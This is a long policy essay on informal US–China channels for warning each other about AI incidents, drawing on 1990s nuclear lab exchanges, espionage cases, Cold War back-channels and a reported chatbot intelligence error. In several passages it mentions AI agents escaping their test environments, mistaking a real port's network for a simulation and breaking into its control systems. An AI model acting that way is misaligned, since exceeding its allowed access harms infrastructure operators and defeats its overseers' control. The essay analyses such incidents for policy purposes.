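RAND, an American research organisation, draws on the same history to recommend that American experts engage with Chinese ones now, because earlier contact made later cooperation on the locks possible. But it advises them to avoid discussing technical methods, since many of these also help to make AI systems more capable. A test that measures how well a model can hack could be used to train it to hack better. Safety research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips. RAND expects Chinese researchers to discover most of these things anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

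It suggests talking instead about risk management, incident reporting, how to run safety institutes, and red lines (the points at which a system's abilities or behaviour should cause alarm). The United States might even learn more than it taught. RAND pointed out in January 2025 that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still debating it.

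The obvious objection is that these subjects leave out what a warning needs. Even a perfect form for reporting incidents, agreed by both countries, would be useless if nobody was allowed to state the cause. Anthropic's experience offers evidence for and against this objection. The bare news of OpenAI's escape was enough for Anthropic to start its own search, but another developer would have needed the fuller explanation Anthropic reached in September to know that it should examine its models as well as its network settings.

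RAND was writing about regular engagement between the two countries, so it is a little unfair to judge its advice by what an emergency requires. Its line between technical and non-technical subjects is also in the wrong place for a warning. The agent's belief that its surroundings were simulated is a technical fact, but sharing it would give a rival almost nothing. Military planners in Beijing would be far more interested to learn that the agent got into a port's control system in under three hours, which is a plain fact about the incident.

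A more useful rule would sort details by what the recipient could do with them, and lawyers could write much of it before an emergency. An American company could ask the Commerce Department for a licence that names two or three people in China and lists the kinds of detail they may receive in an emergency. The Chinese colleagues would need similar permission from their employers and probably from a security office. They would have to ask in advance, when officials can easily imagine a leak but have no accident to weigh against it.

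## How fear of spying ended one laboratory exchange and limits new ones

Officials who received such a request would probably think of spying before accidents, and they could point to a precedent. In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories ran an exchange with the Chinese institutes that design nuclear warheads. Both governments had agreed to the subjects, and counterintelligence staff briefed the Americans before they travelled. The exchange still broke down in 1999, amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the laboratories never restarted it.

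### From Copenhagen to Mianyang

In 1964 two young physicists, Ray Nix from the United States and Yang Fujia from Fudan University in Shanghai, worked in the same research group in Copenhagen. Nix later worked at Los Alamos, which Yang visited with a Chinese delegation in 1978. Yang seemed to be an ordinary professor, but he knew the founders of China's bomb programme, and for the next 16 years he arranged visits between the two countries' weapons scientists. Hecker, who received some of those visitors as the laboratory's director, recounts this history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

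Hecker first went to China in March 1994, two years after his first trip to the Russian laboratories, and found security at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing lax or missing. He and his colleagues also concluded that China had apparently not designed its warheads to be safe if their explosives went off by mistake, so it relied on careful handling to prevent accidents. He wanted to begin with basic science, as he had in Russia, and move on to warhead safety once the two sides trusted each other.

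Yang advised him by fax to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". The director of the Chinese weapons institute at Mianyang, in Sichuan, could approve visits by foreign scientists himself, but needed his superiors' permission if officials were involved. An informal channel between AI engineers would benefit from a similar rule. China's recent travel approvals for AI staff do the opposite by bringing officials into purely private contacts.

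In July 1994 the State Department authorised contacts with Chinese weapons scientists but limited them to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and an interagency group had to approve each topic. Hecker recalls that most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. His laboratory had to drop the scientific subjects it had discussed in Mianyang that October, and he thinks it lost its close ties with the Chinese scientists as a result.

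The exchange that followed was small, paying at its peak for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three American weapons laboratories, according to Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique published by Stanford University. Each country paid its own costs, so Chinese laboratories received no American money, although Russian ones had.

In August 1997, 18 Chinese scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing for a workshop on how American weapons scientists help their government control nuclear exports. A Chinese participant said afterwards that his institute knew which technologies were critical and "the government has to listen to us". *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) reports this remark. Prindle managed the China work at Sandia, one of the American laboratories.

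The exchange's main achievement was a model system for guarding and counting nuclear material, which the two sides set up near Beijing in July 1998 and showed to Chinese officials and plant managers. They also wrote a primer on the subject in both languages. Later that year they chose their next projects, which included using one of the techniques at a Chinese fuel plant, but the exchange collapsed before they could carry them out, so it installed little of the protection it had demonstrated.

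### The Cox Committee and Wen Ho Lee

In the summer of 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October its staff learned that three years earlier a Chinese "walk-in", a stranger who offers secrets to an intelligence service, had given the CIA a document containing information about the W-88, the most advanced American warhead. The committee held two hearings on the matter and finished its classified report on 3 January 1999. As the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* points out, its record on nuclear secrets was therefore much thinner than its record on the satellite companies.

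The public version appeared in May. The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads and would use it in its next generation of weapons. It also accused Chinese scientists of using visits between the laboratories to get help with weapons problems. According to the committee, they would show an American that they already knew part of an answer and then wait for the rest. In one case, Chinese colleagues pressed an American scientist about a weapons problem. The scientist offered an analogy instead of refusing, and saw at once that they had understood the hint. The committee gave no name or date for this case.

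China's foreign ministry replied that China had never stolen nuclear secrets, and Chinese officials argued that plenty of information about American weapons was already public, the Arms Control Association reported at the time.

On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, who was born in Taiwan. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but never with espionage, and persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

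The *New York Times* later conceded that its coverage had fallen short of its own standards. But Hecker doesn't see Lee as simply a victim. He thinks "mishandling" is too mild a word for what he calls egregious security violations over many years, which Lee committed while the FBI was supposed to be watching him.

### What the exchange itself lost

Johnston and colleagues found no evidence in the committee's report that the exchange had helped China's weapons programme, but acknowledged that the committee might have had evidence it could not declassify. They had some stake in that conclusion, because Marco Di Capua, who wrote their chapter on the exchange, handled Chinese affairs at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and their editor, Michael May, had once directed it.

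The exchange that began in 1995 could not have been the source of the most famous loss, the leak of information about the W-88 warhead. The Chinese document about the W-88 was from 1988, and investigators suspected that the information had leaked between 1984 and 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service. Earlier and looser contacts might have been the source, since Chinese weapons scientists visited Los Alamos in the 1980s. By late 2000, however, the FBI had shifted much of its attention from the laboratories to the Pentagon and its contractors.

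One American scientist did reveal secrets in conversation. In 1997 Peter Lee, who had no connection to the Los Alamos case, admitted that on a 1985 trip to China he had told nuclear scientists there about his classified work on simulating nuclear explosions with lasers. He had also lectured in Beijing in 1997 about tracking submarines by radar. His lawyer said he wanted to help the Chinese scientists and improve his reputation there. Both talks took place outside the exchange, and in 1997 he worked for a private contractor. But an AI engineer eager to impress foreign colleagues could reveal secrets in the same way.

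In an April 1999 damage assessment, American intelligence agencies concluded that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons programme, but they couldn't separate its contribution from those of conferences, contacts with foreign scientists, published information and China's own research, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. An intelligence official told reporters that experts did not know whether China had obtained secret documents or picked up careless remarks by American scientists at meetings, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported.

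Retired Admiral David Jeremiah led a panel of outside experts that reviewed this assessment. Its members included Brent Scowcroft, the former national security adviser, according to the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999). Hecker writes that the panel urged the government to assess the laboratories' foreign contacts separately, because those contacts might be valuable for nuclear safety. He adds that Congress in particular ignored the advice.

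The public record therefore shows that China did spy and that at least one American disclosed too much, but it doesn't connect a known loss to the exchange of 1995 to 1998. The scientist with the analogy might be an exception, if that incident happened during those years. The Cox Committee complained that the government had never weighed such losses against the gains, and Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, complained that the committee hadn't either.

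### Why China did not come back

China broke off the exchange. In February 1999 a Chinese institute told the Americans that joint work on detecting nuclear tests would have to wait for a better time. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, then withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence at an American weapons laboratory would inflame passions. For the next few years the Chinese government allowed no contact with the Energy Department's laboratories.

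By January 2004 relations had improved, and Hu Side, a former head of the Mianyang institute, told Hecker that he wanted to restart the exchange. But Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of China's warhead research, insisted on a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, favoured resuming the exchange, but he could get the Bush administration to accept only "legal", not "beneficial", because the Cox report had persuaded too many people that the cooperation had not been beneficial.

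Hu explained why the general would not give way. The Chinese public had known little about its own bomb programme until the Chinese media reported the committee's accusations, which many people believed. Even the relatives and friends of scientists who had spent their lives on the programme thought the scientists had copied the Americans. The government arranged a gala and gave the scientists medals to restore their standing.

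The United States and China later cooperated on civilian nuclear security. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear arms, proposed restarting the laboratory exchange, beginning with its less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The weapons laboratories did not restart it. China's weapons institutes kept up the exchanges they had begun with their Russian counterparts in the early 1990s, and these were still under way in 2020, according to a letter from that year. Ending the American exchange therefore removed a US view into China's programme without leaving Chinese scientists short of experienced foreign colleagues to learn from.

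### From the China Initiative to AI secrets

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft on China's behalf. By December 2021 a database built by *MIT Technology Review* listed 77 cases against more than 150 people. Nearly nine in ten of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned research integrity, and in most of these prosecutors accused academics of hiding ties to China without alleging that they had passed on any secrets.

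Several of those academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology four months later. But a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, and the official responsible acknowledged that the initiative had given the impression that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China.

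One of the initiative's successes shows why security officers distrust friendly contact between engineers. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer using a false name, arranged for an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The invitation would have looked much like an ordinary academic one. The FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to help the bureau. In 2018 Xu went to Belgium to meet the engineer and collect more information, and Belgian police arrested Xu. An American jury convicted him in 2021.

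The initiative also changed the behaviour of people who had done nothing wrong. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22 and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so these figures could be too high. Using publication records, Philippe Aghion and other economists found that after 2018 Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans turned towards other co-authors. Trade disputes began around then, so the initiative probably wasn't the only cause.

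These findings matter for AI because the engineers most likely to have friends in China and speak their language are often Chinese or Chinese American. Their contacts are the most useful for an informal channel, but they also have the most to fear from using them.

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other AI companies had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of Chinese spying. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while he was setting up a company in China.

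In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report in November.

None of this copying required a conversation between engineers, so rules against private contact would not have prevented it. Linwei Ding had access to the files as an employee, and a company can distil a model by sending it a great many questions. But the accusations make private contact harder, because the Chinese engineers best able to use a technical warning work for companies that the US government accuses of stealing. An American lawyer would hesitate to approve a call to one of these engineers. The engineers may be just as reluctant if they feel as China's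 weapons scientists did when the public decided that their life's work was copied.

### Both sides come to look

American scientists also visited China to collect information. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He went as a private citizen and told his hosts he was interested in geology. They let him take some rock from their drilling, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse. When five Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, three of them worked in foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew this.

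American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of China's nuclear weapons more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). As in Kazakhstan, the type of rock affects how large a test looks from a distance.

In 1996 the Americans suggested that both countries compare the vibrations from their mining explosions, which would make it easier to tell a mine blast from a secret nuclear test. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared revealing how powerful they had been. Prindle notes that the American embassy valued the 1997 export workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work. A Chinese security officer could have seen that access as a reason to cancel the workshop.

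Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about the details of American weapons than about how American laboratories chose problems, trained people and checked computer models against experiments. Such knowledge stays useful longer than a stolen design, and no classification rule covers it. Chinese AI researchers might value a dialogue for the same reason, even if nobody said anything secret. They would learn how an American company investigates a failed test and who has the authority to stop a test.

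Former American officials now defend AI talks partly on these grounds. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from learning about China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument is a good way to persuade Congress, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to send only people who know very little.

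This problem affects a warning less than a general dialogue, because the sender means to give the information away. But it returns with follow-up questions. If the port's security staff asked the California engineer which other control systems the agent could enter, the engineer could not tell whether they wanted to repair those systems or attack them.

The engineer might not even know who the friend works for. At a banquet in Washington in 1979, Agnew chatted with a Chinese physicist he knew as K.C. Wang and told him that his own interest was "defense science". Wang replied that this was nice. Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

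### What the safeguards cost

The organisers of the 1990s exchange expected both spying and accusations of spying. Johnston and colleagues describe the organisers' precautions in detail, and the table pairs most of them with a likely drawback. The table also includes the common practice of meeting in a third country.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs in candour |
|---|---|---|
| Officials approve topics in advance | Talk drifting towards secrets | Nobody can pursue an unexpected subject |
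| Escorts accompany visitors, who stay out of secret areas | Guests seeing or taking something sensitive | Hosts show only what they have prepared |
| Delegates travel together, bring interpreters and speak only English | A recruiter getting one person alone | Few private talks, and fluent speakers of Chinese can't use it |
| Security staff brief travellers and question them afterwards | Unnoticed attempts at recruitment | Each side assumes that its remarks will reach an intelligence service |
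| The two sides meet in a third country | The host bugging rooms or searching bags | Some people can't get permission to travel |

Advance approval of topics would hinder warnings the most. The exchange's list of approved topics barely changed between 1995 and 1999, and a list like that would not include an AI accident that nobody expected. Officials could approve types of event instead, such as any unintended intrusion into the other country's systems, and specify which details engineers may share.

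The rule against being alone is easier to adapt. Two engineers could make the call to Shanghai together, so that each could testify to what the other had said. The friend would probably speak less freely in front of a stranger and might not mention that officials in Beijing were alarmed. That may partly protect the friend, since Chinese law could punish the friend for saying so.

Questioning the engineers afterwards is awkward between friends, but it helps a warning reach the government, which has to hear it anyway. It would be more honest to tell the friend at the start that American officials will get a full account of the call, so the friend can decide what to say, and to assume that Chinese officials will get one too. A written message would also help the engineer, if both sides kept copies and someone in Congress later asked what a Chinese company had learned.

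Meetings in third countries have worked well for making acquaintances. Nix and Yang might never have met without Copenhagen, and the later visits depended heavily on Yang. But a neutral country offers less protection than it seems to, as Xu discovered in Belgium, and Chinese travel limits also make it less useful. After 2013 China severely restricted foreign travel by the nuclear experts who met Hecker's group from Stanford University, so the group moved its workshops to Stanford's centre at Peking University. Chinese participants could go there without leaving the country, and the Americans had their own building to meet in.

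The safeguards did not save the exchange, although its organisers had listed as a risk that even an imagined security lapse could end the programme or a scientist's career. Johnston and colleagues make a good case that the controls protected secrets, but few people outside the agencies knew about the controls, and in 1999 many newspaper readers had no reason to doubt that Chinese scientists had been wandering around American weapons laboratories. An AI channel would be safer from this sort of scandal if its organisers published their rules from the start and regularly told legislators in both parties what it had discussed.

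Choosing the right subject may protect secrets better than escorting visitors does. Hecker visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010, travelling through Beijing, and after each trip he compared notes with Hu and his colleagues. He had seen North Korea's facilities, which they had not, and they could compare the country's progress with the early years of China's own programme. Both sides passed what they learned to their governments. Hecker thinks this improved the governments' assessments, though he admits his own reports had little effect on American policy.

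This informal technical channel between American and Chinese weapons experts was already working a few years after the Cox report. The experts were discussing a third country's weapons, so neither side had to reveal much about its own. AI engineers could begin the same way, by comparing observations of a freely downloadable model that was misbehaving in both countries. The port case would be much harder to start with, because every useful fact about it belongs to one side or the other.

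## Whether an unofficial warning would be believed

Suppose the lawyers have cleared the California engineer's message, and the friend in Shanghai has passed it to the officials investigating the port. Those officials have to decide how much to trust it. They could receive the same message after an American accident or an American attack, and nobody in Washington has vouched for it.

### What deniability buys and what it costs

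Deniability lets people speak before their governments have agreed on anything. The engineer can call while officials in Washington are still arguing over which department is responsible, and if the call goes badly, the American government can truthfully deny making it. Deniability also helps the receiving government. If Beijing has publicly denounced the intrusion and stopped answering the hotline, as it has in past crises, it can still quietly find out what the engineer knows.

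The drawback is that what the engineer says binds nobody. If the company promises that it has shut the agent down and another of its agents turns up in a second port, China cannot hold any government to that promise.

The listener may also be wrong about whom the messenger speaks for. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's chief in Washington, met John Scali, an ABC News reporter, and they discussed a deal in which the Soviets would withdraw their missiles and the Americans would promise not to invade Cuba. The White House took this for an offer from the Kremlin and sent Scali back with an encouraging answer. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who studied KGB records after the Cold War, found no sign that Moscow had authorised the offer, and Feklisov had reported that the idea was Scali's. The mistake did little harm, because Khrushchev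 was already moving towards similar terms.

A government can also send a false message through an honest person. From 1961 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington as a journalist, met regularly with Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. In early October 1962 he brought an assurance from Khrushchev that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. About a week later an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites there. Historians generally think nobody had told Bolshakov about the missiles, in which case his sincerity made the lie more convincing.

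An engineer would be even easier to use than Bolshakov, because the engineer trusts the logs. An intelligence agency could have someone inside the company choose the port as a target and leave the test connected to the internet. The engineer would then find what looked like a careless mistake and report it in good faith.

### How far a message should move a suspicion

Officials who suspect an attack can use a simple rule, a form of Bayes' rule, to work out how much a message should change their minds:

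odds of attack after the message = odds of attack before it × P(message if attack) / P(message if accident)

P stands for probability, and the odds are the chance that it was an attack divided by the chance that it was an accident. A 20% chance of attack gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

All the numbers below are invented. Chinese officials start by thinking there is a 20% chance that the intrusion was an attack, and they consider what an American company would probably do if it was and if it wasn't.

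| What reaches the officials | Probability after an accident | Probability during an attack | Suspicion of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare assurance that it was an accident | 0.6 | 0.3 | 11% |
| Technical detail they can check | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.4% |
| Silence, where they expected the bare assurance | 0.4 | 0.7 | 30% |

A bare assurance is twice as likely after an accident as during an attack, so it halves the odds of an attack from 0.25 to 0.125, a chance of 11%. A company that had an accident is a little less likely to send checkable detail, because its lawyers may object. But an attacker could seldom supply such detail, so receiving it cuts the odds of an attack from 0.25 to 0.025.

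Under this rule, the effect of the call also depends heavily on how much the officials already suspect an attack. If the port's security service is already 90% sure of one, the bare assurance lowers that only to 82%, and even the checkable detail lowers it only to 47%. The engineer therefore does better to call before the port's report has persuaded too many people, although that leaves less time to check the facts.

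Real officials won't do this arithmetic, and two of them could disagree widely about the inputs. They would probably disagree most about the chance of receiving such a message during an attack. An official who believes that American companies do whatever American intelligence asks would think that chance is high and learn almost nothing from the message.

### When the channel goes quiet

A channel that goes quiet can do harm by raising suspicion. In this example, silence raises the suspicion to 30% only because the officials expected to hear something. Without a channel, nobody in Shanghai would have been waiting for a call, and the suspicion would have stayed at 20%.

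How much harm a channel does depends on what the government would have done without it. Suppose China would retaliate if it thought an attack at least 25% likely. If its initial estimate were 20%, it would wait without a channel, but with one it would retaliate in the four accidents out of ten when no assurance came. If its initial estimate were 35%, it would retaliate every time without a channel, but a bare assurance would lower the estimate to 21% and stop it. The channel would then prevent retaliation after six accidents in ten, but it would also make China stand down in three real attacks out of ten, and a Chinese general could reasonably object to the channel for that reason.

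An informal channel is most useful when someone is suspicious enough to act but a message could still change their mind. In calmer times, it may cause more worry than it relieves, at least if people expect too much of it.

Silence becomes stronger evidence of an attack as time passes. OpenAI needed more than a week to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, so a day without news from an American company means very little. If only a tenth of companies would call within a day of an accident, and a twentieth during an attack, a silent first day would raise officials' suspicion of an attack only from 20% to 21%. Two weeks of silence would give them better reason to worry. Washington has probably learned to read less into an unanswered hotline for a similar reason, since Beijing has failed to answer calls about both accidents and grievances.

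In the sample warning, the engineer promised to write again at noon the next day. That promise makes the warning more convincing, but if a lawyer blocks the second message, the silence will look much worse than if the engineer had promised nothing. The company should clear both messages before it sends the first, even if the second is only a note that there is nothing to add. The two sides could also agree on a short holding message, such as "I can't discuss this now, but the line is working", which either engineer may send without asking anyone.

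### Cheap talk and evidence the listener can check

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. In the standard model, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the listener can learn less from such a message as the two sides' interests diverge, and nothing once they diverge far enough.

The claim "It was an accident" is hard to make credible through cheap talk. After a real accident, both governments want China to believe it, but the American government wants this just as much after a secret attack, so it has every reason to send the same message. If attackers sent it as often as innocent governments did, the two probabilities in the rule would be equal and the message would not change China's belief. The example assumes that attackers send it only half as often, since some might want the victim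 to know who attacked and others might not trust an engineer to lie convincingly.

That assumption becomes less safe as the channel succeeds, because once Chinese officials start to believe assurances without evidence, an attacker has more reason to arrange a false one.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently analysed the disclosure of evidence that a sender can withhold but not fake. A seller with a good inspection report will show it to buyers. Buyers then assume that anyone who shows nothing has a worse report, so sellers with middling reports show theirs too, and eventually only the worst stay silent. By this reasoning, a company whose logs prove an accident should show them, and Chinese officials should suspect a company that refuses.

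But this reasoning can fail for the port. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers can safely stay silent if buyers don't know whether the sellers have a report, and an AI company may not have found the right logs yet. Disclosure can also be harmful to the company or illegal, as it may be with these logs, so the company may refuse only out of legal caution.

Computer logs are also easy to fake, so the useful details are those the port can check against its own records. Suppose the agent treated the port's network as the mock one and began by trying to log in to machines using names from the mock network. The port would have a record of those failed attempts. If the engineer listed the names before anyone in Shanghai had mentioned them, officials could check the list against that record. A match would be stronger evidence than the times and addresses. An attacker could still have staged the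 failed logins, but only by planning the cover story before the attack.

A company could make its account of an accidental intrusion more believable by publishing a digital fingerprint of each test's instructions before running the test. The fingerprint is a short code that doesn't reveal the instructions but no longer matches if someone alters them. After an intrusion, the company could show the instructions to a few people in China, who could check them against the code. A match would prove that the company had written the instructions before the intrusion, but not that they were the real reason for it.

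The officials also need to know that the caller is the engineer, because software can now imitate a familiar voice. The friend in Shanghai should hang up and call the engineer back on a number the two have used before.

### Secret reassurance between enemies

Private messages between governments have worked better than the theory of cheap talk would predict. In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, Yarhi-Milo points out that secret reassurance has sometimes brought cooperation, and even peace, between longtime adversaries. Her theory explains when a leader can convince an enemy in private without making an obvious sacrifice.

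An unofficial message can be believable partly because sharing it puts the sender at risk. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within four or five months if the Soviets kept the promise secret. When Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev recording the arrangement, Kennedy handed it back. According to Dobrynin's cable home, Kennedy said that such letters could surface one day and ruin his political career. The United States could deny the promise and the Soviets couldn't enforce it, but they knew that revealing it would hurt the Kennedys. The United States had removed the missiles by the following April.

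The engineer's call can be credible in the same way. A Chinese official who knows that the engineer could lose a job or face a lawsuit for calling without permission has some reason to think the call is sincere. An advance licence naming the people who may talk makes a call much more likely, but it removes most of the risk that made the call convincing and makes the call look more like a message from the American government. The licence is probably still worthwhile, because an engineer who fears prosecution will usually not call at all, though a licensed engineer will need better evidence to be believed.

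Keeping up a lie may also be harder than it looks. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a formal model in which states can credibly reassure each other just by maintaining a cooperative outward stance. Contrary to the usual view, posing as friendly hampers a hostile state in this model, because it must hide its real policy while carrying it out. Deception may be similarly hard at a company whose engineers talk to Chinese colleagues every month about small failures. To stage an accident there, a government would have to deceive those engineers or recruit them, and then keep their stories consistent with months of earlier conversation. One sudden call from a stranger would be far easier to arrange.

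The best evidence on how officials weigh such messages comes from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to the city. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the crisis to compare the effects of public statements, private statements and events. It found that events shaped American leaders' views more than any diplomatic message did, because leaders received so many messages that they struggled to pick out the meaningful ones. But private messages were more precise than public statements, even though public statements are supposed to be more credible because a leader suffers politically for going back on them.

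The Berlin documents mostly concern whether the Soviets were willing to fight, and it may be harder to convince someone that an intrusion was unintended. The result still suggests that the Chinese would be more likely to believe the engineer if they could also see supporting evidence. If the engineer says that the company shut the agent down at 11:40, the port's staff can check whether the activity stopped then. A company that halted all its tests and announced it, as Anthropic did in July, would also be making a sacrifice that an attacker might prefer to avoid.

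### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, the US military reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship after a chatbot's mistake led it to a false belief. All public accounts of the episode go back to one CNN story of 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. According to the long extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them described the preparations for boarding and two described the aircraft in the air, with one person describing both. A single source said the report had "almost started a war".

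The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Neither government appears to have confirmed or denied the story since. Four sources broadly agree, which is fairly good evidence that the military prepared to stop the ship because of a bad report, but much weaker evidence of how close the two countries came to war, since that would have depended on what China did next.

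The analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, and it combined public information with secret intercepts before reaching its false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the military's standard format, and Schuler writes that this apparently made it look like an ordinary intelligence report.

The updating rule helps to explain why commanders believed the report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one such ship in a hundred carries parts for nuclear weapons, and that an analyst would report the parts half the time if they were there. If analysts wrongly report such parts on one harmless ship in a thousand, a report makes it about 83% likely that the parts are aboard. If a chatbot detects real parts as often but makes that mistake on one harmless ship in twenty, its report makes it only about 9% likely. The commanders presumably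 assumed something like the first error rate, because nobody had told them that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

An outside contact could not easily have corrected the mistake at the time. Nobody in China knew that the Americans had a question, and asking it would have warned the ship. A Chinese denial would also have been weak evidence, since China would have denied that the ship carried weapons parts whether or not it did. In a similar case in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and did not believe China's denial. The ship spent weeks at sea until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia with American experts present, which found no such chemicals. That inspection settled the question, but in 2026 there was no time for one because the aircraft were already in the air.

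The people who could have helped were Americans. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, but an official told CNN that a government system would probably be a modified commercial one. Engineers at the company that built it may have known how often it misread documents like manifests, but they would have needed a way to reach the analyst's command. Officials caught the mistake by looking more closely at the report, and the ship sailed on.

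If American troops had instead boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, an engineer could have told a Chinese colleague how a chatbot can invent a cargo. But China would have had little reason to believe that such an error had caused the boarding, because the United States could have blamed a chatbot even if it had meant to humiliate China. The analyst's exchange with the chatbot was the best evidence against that suspicion, but it contained secret intercepts that the United States would not release.

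Private experts could do more before such a crisis. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no standard rules for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Experts from both countries could compare how often models produce false facts from shipping documents, and which checks catch them, without discussing any real operation. Shen Yi of Fudan University made a similar argument in a Chinese state-run newspaper, saying that cooperation need not involve core algorithms, military models or sensitive data (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the same newspaper that analysts should keep to the old practice of checking information against several sources.

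That advice is sound, but following it requires no contact between rivals. Biddle stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision. A shared list of warning signs in AI agents' behaviour would not have caught it, because the chatbot had answered the question it was asked and the analyst had passed the answer on.

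## What contacts between American and Chinese AI experts have done so far

In the port case, the California engineer already has a friend in Shanghai. American and Chinese AI experts have been meeting. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who surveyed some of the participants in 2026. The dialogues have produced a glossary, several joint statements and many acquaintances. But the participants are mostly professors, former officials and heads of institutes, and the big Chinese AI companies seem to have largely stayed away.

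### Seven years of Brookings and Tsinghua

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a private dialogue on AI and national security. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by a recent graduate, counts twelve rounds since then, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, pay for the dialogue, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget, though Beijing could still do so by keeping the Chinese participants at home.

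The dialogue's main published result is a glossary from August 2024, which the two institutions updated in January 2026. It sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side without trying to merge them. The essay calls it more precise than anything the American government has produced on the subject, but criticizes the lack of any process for passing its definitions to the agency that writes American technical standards.

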